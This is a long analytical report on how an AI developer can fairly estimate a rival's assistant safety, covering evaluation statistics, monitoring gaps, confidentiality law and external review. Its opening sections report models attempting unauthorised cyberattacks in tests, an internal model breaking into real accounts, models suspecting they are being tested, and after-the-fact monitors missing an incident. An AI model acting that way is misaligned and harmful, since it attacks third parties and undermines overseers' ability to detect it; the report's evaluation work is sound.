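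|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Each company has one model near the top and one at the bottom, so the test does not show which company is safer. It also does not rank the products as sold, because the institute had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

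In an invented example, one model attempts an attack in 60% of runs, and its developer's filter stops 99% of attempts. Another model attempts an attack in 7% of runs, and its filter stops 80%. With the filters on, the first product carries out an attack in 0.6% of runs and the second in 1.4%, so the first product is safer even though its model attempts more attacks. Real filters can have a large effect. Anthropic says the cyber filters on its Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents in its own exercises. Testing without filters is still useful because it shows what the model would do if somebody got around them.

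The two scores of 0% are also less reassuring than they look. When GPT-5.5 did not attack, its written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles rather than the harm or the limits of the task, so it might attack if the obstacles were smaller. Opus 5.5 gave better reasons, but the newer Anthropic models often suspected that they were being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether these models had become safer or just better at recognising tests. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2% of its runs.

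By contrast, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have behaved worse than it would have on the real internet. The attacks were still outside its instructions.

The rates also depend heavily on the scenario. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack in the institute's 100 scenarios, but it frequently did when Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the July incident. In Anthropic's recreation of one of its own incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 each did so roughly 30% of the time, though neither exceeded 1% in the institute's scenarios. Both evaluators found Mythos 5 the worst of the models they tested, so A can be fairly confident in that finding but should put much less trust in any single percentage.

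An evaluator can sometimes see more than a model's behaviour. METR has an agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information.

### Open weights

If B had published its model's weights, A could run the model on its own computers as often as it liked. B could not change the model during the tests or see A's questions. A could estimate the rate of rare failures from a million conversations instead of 300, and check how easily somebody could remove the safeguards by further training.

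A could also look inside the model while it worked, as Anthropic did with its own models after the break-ins. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points in the transcript with altered evidence to see whether its actions changed. It also studied the model's internal activity, which requires the weights, for signs that the model's statements did not match its internal state. Anthropic described what it learned from the internal activity as weak evidence, so A should not expect open weights to settle every question about a rival's model.

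An assessor can learn little from open weights about the filters and monitoring that B adds when it runs the model for customers, so testing the bare model will tend to make B's own service look more dangerous than it is. But the bare model is the right thing to test if the question is what a criminal could do with a downloaded copy.

### What stays out of sight

Even by combining these sources, A would learn little about B's internal monitoring. The assistant could give the same answers whether B reviewed every conversation within minutes or reviewed none. Descriptions of monitoring can also mislead. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught behaviour like that in its incidents, but that separate monitors that review transcripts afterwards would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the targets as simulated. An outsider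 who knew only that Anthropic monitored its models would have had no reason to suspect this.

Training methods are just as hard to see from outside, and they matter most if A wants to match B's safety. Järviniemi and colleagues could read the models' full reasoning but lacked the information about training they needed to explain the behaviour with confidence. Anthropic examined its own training data going back to the Claude 4 models and could not find a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, although adding more training environments designed to teach good behaviour reduced the problem. If Anthropic cannot fully explain its own models, A is unlikely to work out B's method from B's answers.

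Unreleased models are the least visible. One of the incidents involved an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5, which broke into other organisations' accounts and stopped when it identified them as real. When Anthropic reran the episode, the model usually continued the attack, so its stopping the first time does not show that it is safer than Mythos 5. No competitor could have discovered any of this if Anthropic had not published it.

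## How can an assessor estimate a rival's safety in good faith?

Company A can't see B's monitoring or training, but it can work out how much the missing information matters. Sometimes B would be safer whatever the missing facts were. In other cases the comparison depends on a single unknown, which A can identify for readers. A's estimate is a good-faith approximation if A uses the best evidence it can lawfully get and states the estimate's sources, range and gaps.

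A reasonable procedure has six steps:

1. Name the alternative, including its version, and the one risk the comparison covers.
2. List the evidence, with dates.
3. Give a range for each system instead of a single figure.
4. State what is unknown, and which way each unknown could move the answer.
5. Check whether the conclusion holds across the whole range.
6. Say what further evidence would settle the question.

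The third step helps avoid false precision, since a single score can hide how little the assessor knows. The fifth step resembles robust decision making, a technique from climate and disaster planning in which analysts test a choice against many plausible futures. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes such techniques as largely untested for frontier AI.

### Putting bounds on what A cannot see

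Economists use a method called partial identification to draw conclusions from incomplete data, usually in the form of a range. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) explains it for non-economists. The analyst first works out what the data show without any assumptions about the missing part, then adds assumptions one at a time.

Suppose A asks B's assistant 1,000 medical questions. A's doctors can judge 900 of the answers and find 9 of them harmful, but the other 100 are too specialised for them. The overall rate of harmful answers is then:

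(share judged × rate among those) + (share not judged × rate among those)

Only the last rate is unknown, and it must lie between 0% and 100%, so B's overall rate is between 0.9% and 10.9%. The range is 10 percentage points wide because nobody could judge 10% of the answers.

A could get a single figure of 1% by assuming that the unjudged answers are like the judged ones. Manski considers this assumption rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. Here it would fail if the assistant did worst on the questions whose answers the doctors could not judge. A weaker assumption is that the unjudged answers are at most five times as likely to be harmful, which gives a range of 0.9% to 1.4%. Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. If A publishes both ranges, readers who doubt the assumption can use the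 wider one.

Asking more questions would not close this gap, because the doctors would be unable to judge about a tenth of the new answers too. Manski therefore distinguishes this gap from sampling error, which comes from testing a limited number of cases. A company that reports only a margin of error accounts for sampling error but may leave out the larger problem.

Many researchers dislike the method because the ranges can be very wide. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar treatment of unanswered survey questions in 1954, but later concluded that it gave values too large to be useful. The complaint is fair if the reader needs an exact figure. But a hospital choosing between two assistants mainly needs to know which is safer, and a wide range is sometimes enough to show that.

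### A worked example

In a hypothetical test, A sends the same 2,000 misuse requests, such as how to forge a prescription, to both assistants through their public interfaces. A's assistant gives harmful help 24 times and B's 8 times. Each company may also have monitoring that prevents some of the resulting harm, for example by closing an account before its owner can use the answer. A knows that its own monitoring prevents half of this harm. It knows nothing about B's monitoring, so it assumes that B prevents anywhere from none to 90%.

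| | A's assistant | B's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers in 2,000 requests | 24 | 8 |
| Observed rate | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| 95% interval for sampling error | 0.81% to 1.78% | 0.20% to 0.79% |
| Share of remaining harm that monitoring stops | 50% | 0% to 90% |
| Rate after monitoring | 0.6% | 0.04% to 0.4% |
| Rate after monitoring, with sampling error | 0.40% to 0.89% | 0.02% to 0.79% |

The intervals in the third row come from a formula called the Wilson interval, which *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also uses for rates of unsafe answers:

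(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of answers and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The choice of formula matters when failures are rare. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the width of the usual textbook interval shrinks towards zero as the rate does. If B's assistant had failed 0 times in 2,000, the textbook formula would put its true rate at exactly zero, while the Wilson interval would allow up to 0.19%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared methods on simulated yes-or-no data and found the Wilson interval to be one of the two best.

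B's assistant looks safer than A's at every point estimate, but that conclusion does not hold across the whole range once A allows for sampling error. Even if B's monitoring stops nothing, the estimated rate is 0.4% for B's assistant and 0.6% for A's. With sampling error included, the two ranges overlap between 0.40% and 0.79%.

A can also put a range on the difference between the two rates. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, finds the lower bound by subtracting the highest value of one quantity from the lowest value of the other, and the upper bound by subtracting the lowest value of the first from the highest value of the second. By this method, B's rate could be anything from 0.87 percentage points lower than A's to 0.38 points higher. Such bounds are generally wider than they need to be. A more exact calculation, for the case in which B has no monitoring,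 gives a range from nearly 0.6 points lower to about 0.2 points higher, so A's assistant could still be the safer one.

Either A or B could settle this. A could send 20,000 requests. If the failure rates stayed the same, A's range after monitoring would be 0.53% to 0.68%, and B's would reach at most 0.50% even with no monitoring. B could instead show that its monitoring stops at least half of the remaining harm, which would bring the top of its range just below the bottom of A's.

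But A could not learn how good B's monitoring is from any number of requests. Even with unlimited testing, A might learn that B's assistant was safer without learning whether it was 1.5 or 15 times safer. The figure of 15 also depends on A's guess that B's monitoring stops no more than 90%. That guess doesn't affect which assistant A finds safer, because that finding depends only on the bottom of the range for B's monitoring.

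A could honestly publish this sentence, with the table and the dates and versions tested:

> Company B's assistant appears safer than ours on these misuse requests, but we cannot see its monitoring, and given sampling error, our tests do not rule out that ours is safer.

The hospital can use a rule that Manski recommends, minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose worst possible mistake is smallest. Buying A's assistant could leave the hospital with a rate up to 0.87 points higher than necessary, compared with up to 0.38 points for B's. The rule therefore favours B's assistant, if the hospital cares only about this risk and the assistants are otherwise equal.

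### Assumptions that could change the answer

The figures in the table are comparable only if the requests were equally new to both assistants. If A had already trained its assistant on them, the assistant would probably fail on more than 1.2% of fresh requests, and B's true lead would be larger than the table shows.

A's estimate that its monitoring stops 50% of the remaining harm could also be wrong. If the monitoring stops more than two-thirds, A's rate falls below 0.4%, and B no longer has the lower rate at every point estimate. A should therefore publish how it measured the 50%.

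Counting failures accurately is hard, particularly if A uses an AI model as the judge. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how a judge can make two equally safe systems appear to differ. In its example, both systems fail half the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's answers correctly. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so on average it reports failure rates of 46% and 60%.

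At rates as low as A's and B's, a handful of mistakes would do the same. If each assistant gave 8 harmful answers and the judge wrongly flagged another 16 of A's, the result would be the 24 and 8 in the table. A's staff should therefore read all 32 flagged answers themselves, plus a random sample of the others to look for harm the judge missed. They should also keep every answer, because Chouldechova and colleagues found that outsiders often cannot correct such errors later without detailed records.

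Both assistants must also face the same test. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a study that gave one attack method 392 tries per request and counted the best, but gave a competing method only one. An attack that works 1% of the time will work at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. They also found that some "harmful" requests in published tests were harmless, such as a question about how to use adult dating apps. A should not count an answer to such a question as a failure.

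A should also test both assistants through the same kind of interface. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) tested several assistants on one scenario, 30 times in each set-up. On one measure of protective behaviour, the 95% interval for Claude was 70% to 95% through the API but 7% to 34% in one set-up with the ordinary user interface. A single scenario is weak evidence about the models in general.

Finally, the 95% intervals cover only the kinds of request that A sent, not dangers that appear only in rare situations. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves, for a simplified version of this problem, that even a tester who chooses each question based on earlier answers can miss such dangers. A tester with access to the model's internals avoids this limit.

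### MARIA: comparing systems without right answers

A knows what a good assistant should do when someone asks for help with forging a prescription. For other tasks there may be no agreed right answer, or it may take years to emerge. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, propose a way to compare two systems in such cases. They work at CSIRO's Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, and designed the method for organisations that want to replace an existing process with AI. It assesses marginal risk, with the old system as the baseline, using three kinds of relative evaluation:

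- **Predictability:** whether a system gives consistent answers when the evaluator repeats a question, rewords it or changes a setting.
- **Capability:** how well and how efficiently a system performs its task. Chen and colleagues assume that a more capable system could also do more harm if nobody controls it.
- **Interaction dominance:** how the systems do against each other in games with automatic scoring. In one game, each tries to change the other's beliefs and loses points for changing its own without good reason.

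An evaluator can compare systems on one, two or all three dimensions. One system "dominates" another only if it is at least as good on every chosen dimension and better on at least one. Otherwise, the evaluator reports that the systems are incomparable and says which further tests might help.

In the case study, an organisation has two people score each written application from 1 to 5 on several criteria. A third steps in if their weighted totals differ by more than a set amount, such as one point. The organisation wanted to replace one of the first two scorers with a language model, but it had no record of which past decisions had been correct. Chen and colleagues had each application scored ten times, then reworded and reordered the material to see whether the scores changed.

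The human and AI reviewers each scored consistently, but at systematically different levels, so the organisation couldn't simply swap one for the other. The AI was slightly more sensitive to wording, and it agreed with people less than people agreed with one another. It saved time, but its scores may have favoured large vendors, and instructions hidden in an application could manipulate it. The study covers only the first two of the method's four phases. It also did not test the method on a competitor, because both systems belonged to the same organisation.

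A could carry out some of MARIA alone:

| Part of the method | What A needs from B |
|---|---|
| Repeating and rewording questions | The public interface |
| Capability tests and games | The public interface, and terms of use that allow them |
| Changing settings such as randomness | An interface that offers those settings |
| Recording log probabilities, the model's own scores for how likely each word was | An interface that reveals them |
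| Running both systems with identical configurations | B's hidden instructions and settings |
| Checking that neither system learned from the other's data | B's training records |

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts log probabilities as "grey-box" access, between asking the model questions and seeing everything inside it. If two assistants agree only because one learned from the other, their agreement doesn't show whether either was right, which is why the last row matters.

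MARIA has a more serious weakness for A's purpose, because an assistant that recommends the same wrong dose every time would get a perfect score for self-consistency. The method also assumes that the existing system's risk is tolerable, which may be reasonable for a review process that has run for years but not for a competitor's new assistant. A could use the predictability tests to find questions on which B's assistant is erratic, and then ask a doctor to judge those answers. A should not present the consistency scores themselves as a measure of safety.

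### When A knows a method only by its results

B may publish a safeguard's results without explaining how the safeguard works. A then has to estimate how well the same method would work on its own assistant, and the reported figure is a poor guide.

Suppose B reports that a new filter stops 800 of 1,000 dangerous requests. A's existing filter stops 900 of the same 1,000. If A added B's filter and the two made mistakes independently, 20 dangerous requests would get through instead of 100. But given only the two success rates, the number could be anywhere from 0, if B's filter catches everything A's misses, to 100, if it catches nothing A's misses. Mathematicians call such limits Fréchet bounds, and Manski lists them among the early forms of partial identification.

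That calculation also assumes that B's filter would work as well on A's product as on B's. Manski calls applying a result to new circumstances on untenable assumptions "wishful extrapolation". Such a transfer is especially doubtful for a training method, since its effect may depend on the model's size, earlier training and initial faults. The performance of a filter that only reads incoming requests should depend less on the model, but it still depends on what users ask.

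*CorrectGuard* (2026) offers some evidence from tools that estimate from outside when a safety filter has made a mistake. It tests them by leaving out one of 13 datasets at a time and measuring their performance on it. The tools could find many more of the errors without access to the filter's internals, but how well they worked depended strongly on the filter, the tool's training and the dataset left out. A should expect at least as much variation when it borrows a safeguard it has never seen.

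Sound results from B show that a better score is achievable, and if B publishes the test, A can run it on its own assistant to learn how far behind it is. But A cannot infer from those results how much B's method would reduce its own failure rate, what the method would cost, or how many harmless requests it would block. A can reduce this uncertainty only by building and testing something similar, and until then an honest forecast should range from no improvement upwards.

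### Telling honest error from bad faith

An assessor can follow all six steps and still misjudge B's safety. It can also follow them with the answer already decided, because it has an interest in looking safe. Manski calls it "conflating science and advocacy" when researchers choose their assumptions to produce a predetermined conclusion. Readers can't see A's intentions, but they can check whether A's method could have found B safer.

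A simple check is to swap the names. Suppose A claimed that its monitoring stops 70% of the remaining harm, cutting its rate to 0.36%, and said it was therefore safer than B at 0.4%. That comparison would count A's monitoring but assume B's had no effect. If B had made the same kind of comparison in its own favor, A would have objected immediately. A might have made the mistake innocently, by filling in only the figures it had, but it should withdraw the claim as soon as somebody points out the mistake.

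Readers can also ask what A decided before it saw the results. A dated plan that specifies the requests, the judge and the number of tries makes it much harder for A to run five tests and publish only the most flattering one. A company without such a plan may just have been in a hurry, and it can largely make up for the omission by listing every comparison it ran, including those it dropped.

The direction of the errors is also informative, because honest mistakes should sometimes help B and sometimes hurt it. If A made ten doubtful choices and each was independently as likely to favour either side, all ten would favour A only about once in 1,000 times. Real choices are rarely so independent, since a single misunderstanding can tilt several of them. A one-sided pattern is therefore a reason to ask A for an explanation, but it doesn't prove dishonesty.

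An assessor can also mislead more subtly by using wide ranges. A could write that "the ranges overlap, so there is no evidence of a difference", which would hide that B did better on every point estimate. It could also widen the overlap by testing only 200 requests when it could easily have tested 2,000. An honest author says which party the evidence favors and takes any easy step that would narrow the range. Here, A could send more requests and ask B one question about its monitoring.

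A's response to a correction is probably the best evidence of good faith. Suppose B shows that A's judge misread 20 tactful refusals as harmful answers. A company that had made an honest mistake would recount the answers for both assistants, change the figure and put the correction where readers of the original will see it. If A keeps the old figure in its sales material, readers have no reason to treat the error as an accident.

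## What can be said when the facts are confidential?

Company A has so far relied on B's public interface and published documents, so its estimate contained no confidential information. Suppose an engineer who worked on B's monitoring then joins A, or B shows A some internal results under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that requires A to keep them private. A now has much better evidence that B's assistant is safer, but it may not be free to publish it.

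Several kinds of law and contract limit what A can say. Most protect the workings of B's safeguard or restrict how A obtains information. Very few would stop A from reporting that B's assistant did better in tests run through the public interface.

### Trade secrets and non-disclosure agreements

In both the US and the EU, information is a trade secret if it has commercial value because it is not generally known and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. B's training method would probably qualify, but the answers its assistant gives to any paying customer would not. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act and the EU Trade Secrets Directive, both from 2016, let a company study a rival's product once it is on the market. A may therefore try to work out how B's filter operates, unless A has promised not to.

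The engineer is more of a problem because people who change jobs must still keep their former employer's secrets, even though California refuses to enforce most agreements that stop staff from joining a competitor. If the engineer reveals that B's monitoring stops 85% of the remaining harm and A publishes the figure, B could sue both, since A would have known where the figure came from.

A can avoid this by keeping the engineer out of the comparison and using only public evidence. But suppose A's public tests make its own assistant look safer, and the engineer has already warned colleagues that B's monitoring would reverse the result. A cannot publish the engineer's reason, but it shouldn't publish a conclusion that its own staff believe is false. It could report results for the assistants' answers alone and add that it did not test monitoring, which might change which assistant is safer.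 That statement is true and does not depend on anything the engineer disclosed.

An NDA can cover more than trade secret law does, because the parties choose what to include, sometimes even the fact that they are talking. A needs to negotiate before it signs. It could ask for the right to publish which assistant had the lower rate of harmful answers, whatever the result, while keeping the figures and B's methods private. If A waits until it has seen the results, B can refuse publication whenever its assistant did worse.

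### Terms of service

B's terms of service may restrict A's tests even though the product is public. In August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its models for breaking its commercial terms, which barred customers from reverse-engineering the service or using it to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". Anthropic said that OpenAI could still have access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, which it called standard practice in the industry.

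Under terms like these, A's purpose matters. Measuring how often B's assistant misleads patients and publishing the result is not building a competing product, but training A's own assistant on B's answers is. B could plausibly object if A studied B's answers to learn what makes them safer and then improved its own product, although this might protect more patients than the published comparison would. A would be wise to get B's written permission first, and to check the terms in force on the day of the test.

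Some software companies have gone further and forbidden customers to publish any test results. Lawyers call this a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests in the early 1980s embarrassed the database company Oracle. Courts do not always accept such clauses. In 2003, a New York court ordered the antivirus company Network Associates to stop using one. If B's terms contained a DeWitt clause, A could probably still tell readers that the clause kept it from publishing a comparison.

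### Competition law

A does not need B's agreement to publish its own tests, so competition law hardly affects them. That law matters when A asks B for the missing facts. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harm.

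Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies these rules to AI companies that work together on safety. He argues that most such work is probably lawful, but that uncertainty about the limits deters companies from trying it.

| What A and B might do | Felstead's assessment |
|---|---|
| Test each other's models, share incident reports or jointly build a model for safety tests | Unlikely to raise serious concerns |
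| Exchange safety research or access to unreleased models | Risky if it reveals commercial plans, such as prices or release dates |
| Agree to pause development when a model fails a safety test | Considerable risk, because the companies would be restricting output |
| Agree on a minimum price for their safest models | Could be illegal per se, even if the money pays for safety research |

It is safer for A to ask B about safety results than about release plans. For example, A could ask what share of harmful answers B's monitoring stops. Asking when B's new monitoring will be ready is riskier, because the answer could help A time its own release.

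Felstead also examines several schemes for pausing work on dangerous models. A company that pauses without any agreement runs little antitrust risk. By that reasoning, Anthropic's promise to match competitors' safeguards should carry little risk too, because Anthropic made it alone. In a riskier version, every company hires the same auditor and promises to stop work when the auditor reports that a competitor's model has failed. One company's failed test would then reduce another company's output, although Felstead thinks an independent auditor with objective tests would help the companies argue for the rule of reason. An auditor who only compared A's and B's safeguards, and left each company to decide how to respond, should avoid most of this problem.

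Anthropic asked US regulators in 2024 for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination existing law permits. Felstead suggests several ways to provide more certainty:

- Congress could exempt exchanges about AI risks from antitrust law, as it did for cyber threats in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.
- It could extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, under which courts already judge contracts for joint research by the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government can also limit any damages to the actual loss, instead of three times that amount.
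- The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could replace their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024, and include a safe harbour for AI safety.
- A and B could describe their plan to the Department and ask whether it would sue. They could do this now, but the Department may decline to answer, and a favourable answer does not bind it later.

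In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more than guidance, writing that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson replied that everyone should be suspicious of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, since the two together could protect them from new competitors. OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already been doing for several weeks.

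A's question about monitoring probably needs no waiver either. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis, compares exchanges about model vulnerabilities, incidents and defensive techniques to sharing technical information about cyber threats. In 2014, the US agencies said such sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. Discussions of release timing and the pace of development are more likely to raise them. The head of the Department of Justice's antitrust division has also offered to meet any leading AI company that has a concern.

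A's lawyers may still hesitate, because private parties can sue even if the government does not. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports a new lawsuit that accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow technological progress. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that the agencies were revising their guidelines in July 2026. In November, the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking experts whether coordinated delays for safety needed special protection. A cautious company would have its lawyers approve the questions in advance and keep a record of B's answers.

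### Advertising rules

Companies that compare their products with a rival's must also follow advertising law. A 2006 EU directive requires such comparisons to be objective and verifiable, and forbids discrediting the competitor. In the US, the Lanham Act lets a company sue over false or misleading advertising claims about its products. B is unlikely to sue A for writing that B's assistant is safer, so these laws are much more likely to matter if A claims that its own assistant is safer than B's, particularly if A's sales staff hand the assessment to the hospital.

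A third company might object, though, if A calls B's assistant "the safest on the market", because that is also a claim about every assistant A never tested. A can avoid this problem by saying "safer than ours in this test".

### Details that help attackers

In the worked example, B's assistant gave harmful help to 8 of A's 2,000 requests. If A published those 8 requests, anyone could use them to get past B's safeguards. A can publish the rate and the general kind of request, and send the 8 requests to B so B can fix the fault.

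An assessment can also usually report how well a safeguard works without explaining how to defeat it. For example, it can say that a filter stops 95% of dangerous requests, which tells an attacker little, and leave out the fact that the filter ignores text inside images, which an attacker could exploit.

Even a rate can help an attacker choose between products, because A would reveal that its assistant is three times as likely to help as the other one. This hardly matters for forged prescriptions, because a forger can try both assistants and the hospital needs the figure. For biological weapons, A might reasonably give the exact rates only to officials and external reviewers.

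### Saying that an alternative exists

If A may not publish B's results, it may still be able to write:

> We have confidential evidence that another developer's monitoring prevents more of this harm than ours does. We are not allowed to name the developer or publish the figures.

The hospital could then ask every supplier about its monitoring, and A's customers would know that A does not consider its own monitoring the best available. But nobody outside A could check the statement, and B could not correct it. If only two companies sell assistants to hospitals, everyone will also know which developer A means, so A needs to make sure that the NDA allows even an anonymous statement.

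A vague statement is more believable when it goes against its author's interests. If A wrote that confidential evidence showed that its monitoring was better than a rival's, readers would have no reason to believe it.

### Telling a regulator in confidence

A could put the details in an annex that only a regulator sees. In the EU, the AI Office already receives companies' Model Reports almost unredacted. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect the trade secrets and confidential business information they obtain. Authorities may also request only the data they strictly need. In California, large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are exempt from public records requests.

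Putting information about B in a confidential annex does not free A from its promises of confidentiality to B. Many NDAs allow disclosures that the law requires, but that exception does not cover a paragraph about B's monitoring that A volunteers. US trade secret law also protects people who confidentially report a suspected violation of law to an official, but B does not violate the law by having a better safeguard. An official with the power to demand information can solve this by asking A or B directly.

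The annex would reach officials who can press A to improve, but Article 78 would generally stop them from sharing B's secrets with A, and the hospital would learn nothing.

### Redactions with reasons

A company can also write the full comparison, remove the confidential parts from the public version and tell readers that it has done so. Anthropic permits redactions in its Risk Reports mainly to comply with the law or third-party contracts, or to protect its confidential business information, public safety or personal privacy, though other reasons may also qualify. Since July 2026, its policy has required it to disclose that each redaction exists. Anthropic also aims to give a brief reason, though it warns that the reason will often be very general.

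If A followed these rules, the hospital might learn from a footnote that A had removed a passage because of a contract with another company. That is a small clue, but more than the hospital would have if A had never written the passage. Redaction rules apply only to text that exists, so a company that never mentions its rivals has no redaction to disclose or defend.

The policy also treats a report as "significantly redacted" if the missing information is so important that someone with only the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions". The chief executive, the designated safety officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted, and the employees who see the full text can raise concerns.

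Suppose A removed a paragraph admitting that B's monitoring was twice as good as its own. Readers could still judge the risk from A's assistant, so the report would probably pass as not significantly redacted. But if A had argued that its assistant added little to the risk from rivals' products, and had removed the comparison supporting that conclusion, readers could not assess the argument. The test therefore works better when a company cites rivals to excuse its own risk than when it hides the fact that a rival is safer.

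A significantly redacted report must go to an external reviewer only if it also covers a "highly capable" model, one that meets Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The Trust can request a review in other cases, but thezvi notes that it had not done so for the August 2026 report.

Anthropic may withhold material from external reviewers only to comply with legal prohibitions or preserve its legal rights. It could perhaps treat an NDA with a competitor as such a prohibition, in which case the reviewer would not see the competitor's results either. The reviewer must cover four points about the public redactions:

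- their general nature and scope
- whether it agrees with the reasons Anthropic gave
- whether they strike a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency
- whether any of them is material to the reviewer's own disagreements with the report

California's SB 53 has a similar rule for the documents that large developers must publish. Developers may redact what is necessary to protect their own trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The rule does not mention other companies' trade secrets. A could presumably redact B's to comply with trade secret law, but it is less clear whether an NDA alone would justify a redaction.

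### What METR could judge

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows how a reviewer applies the four points. The report was about whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, and METR received the full version, including five passages withheld from the public. Anthropic had labelled four of them as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, but that Anthropic had accurately described it as commercially sensitive. It thought the public safety label should have mentioned operational security too. METR concluded that publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have released some information from one of them.

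Readers can therefore have some confidence that those five passages hid nothing decisive. But METR also relied on answers to more than two dozen questions, and some of those answers led it to drop or downgrade a criticism. It did not review whether Anthropic should have published the answers.

The same gap is larger in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on redactions in that section, but the section's argument relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including a survey of 16 employees about what the model could do. METR did not review the decision to leave this evidence out.

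METR's access still exposed an error that no reader of the public report could have found. Anthropic had written that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold for automating research, but it told METR in correspondence that one of them had never directly answered the question. METR treated the miscount as a significant issue in its original review. It recommends that version to readers over an updated one that anticipates Anthropic's corrections.

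METR was much less able to judge claims about competitors. It agreed that the risk would also be very low in Anthropic's hypothetical industry of similar developers, but it could judge that without information about real competitors.

The sabotage review came closer to a comparison. Anthropic had argued that Claude was unlikely to sabotage research at other AI companies. METR agreed, but wanted Anthropic to state that its argument assumed no other major developer used Claude at scale with weaker safeguards, which could give the model more opportunities for sabotage. But METR could not tell from Anthropic's files how good other companies' safeguards were.

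Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the review of the research section, because the two organisations were still testing the process. It did not veto or remove anything, and it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared. METR wants future agreements to let a company remove only sensitive information. A reviewer who found that a competitor had better safeguards would need that protection from a veto.

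### An intermediary that sees both companies

Someone has to see both A's and B's monitoring to compare them properly. A and B could give their records to an independent organisation that publishes only the comparison. They would have to agree on the measure and the form of the published result before either knew the outcome, because the party that did worse would otherwise have a strong reason to refuse publication.

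Even a brief result can reveal a secret. In the worked example, A's rate of harmful answers was 0.6% after monitoring, and B's was 0.4% before monitoring. If the intermediary reported that B's final rate was less than a quarter of A's (below 0.15%), A could calculate that B's monitoring stopped more than 62.5% of the remaining harmful answers. If the intermediary reported only that B's final rate was lower than A's, A would learn nothing about the monitoring from these figures, because B's rate was already lower before monitoring. B might accept either disclosure, but it should know what A could work out before it agrees.

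The intermediary also has to keep the secrets of competing companies. METR (2026), which works with several AI developers, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed", and limits who knows what. This protects the developers, but the staff who review A might have no access to what their colleagues know about B.

An organisation that holds several companies' secrets is also an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public AI models in March 2026 and used a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. The consequences were limited, but METR regarded both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

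Companies may soon let outsiders see more. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) proposed that AI companies admit independent evaluators such as METR. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, describes the evaluators' access as ongoing and similar to an employee's, covering internal systems, training processes and safety practices. Anthropic committed to this, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it.

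An evaluator with this access could see most of what A cannot learn about B from outside, including how well B's monitoring works. It could compare the two companies only if both gave it access and let it use what it learned at one to judge the other. Ordinary confidentiality agreements would forbid that, so the companies would have to permit it explicitly. Holland & Knight lists trade secrets among the legal risks of such arrangements, and an evaluator that moves between rivals could easily reveal one by accident. Either company could also withdraw, since the pledges are voluntary.

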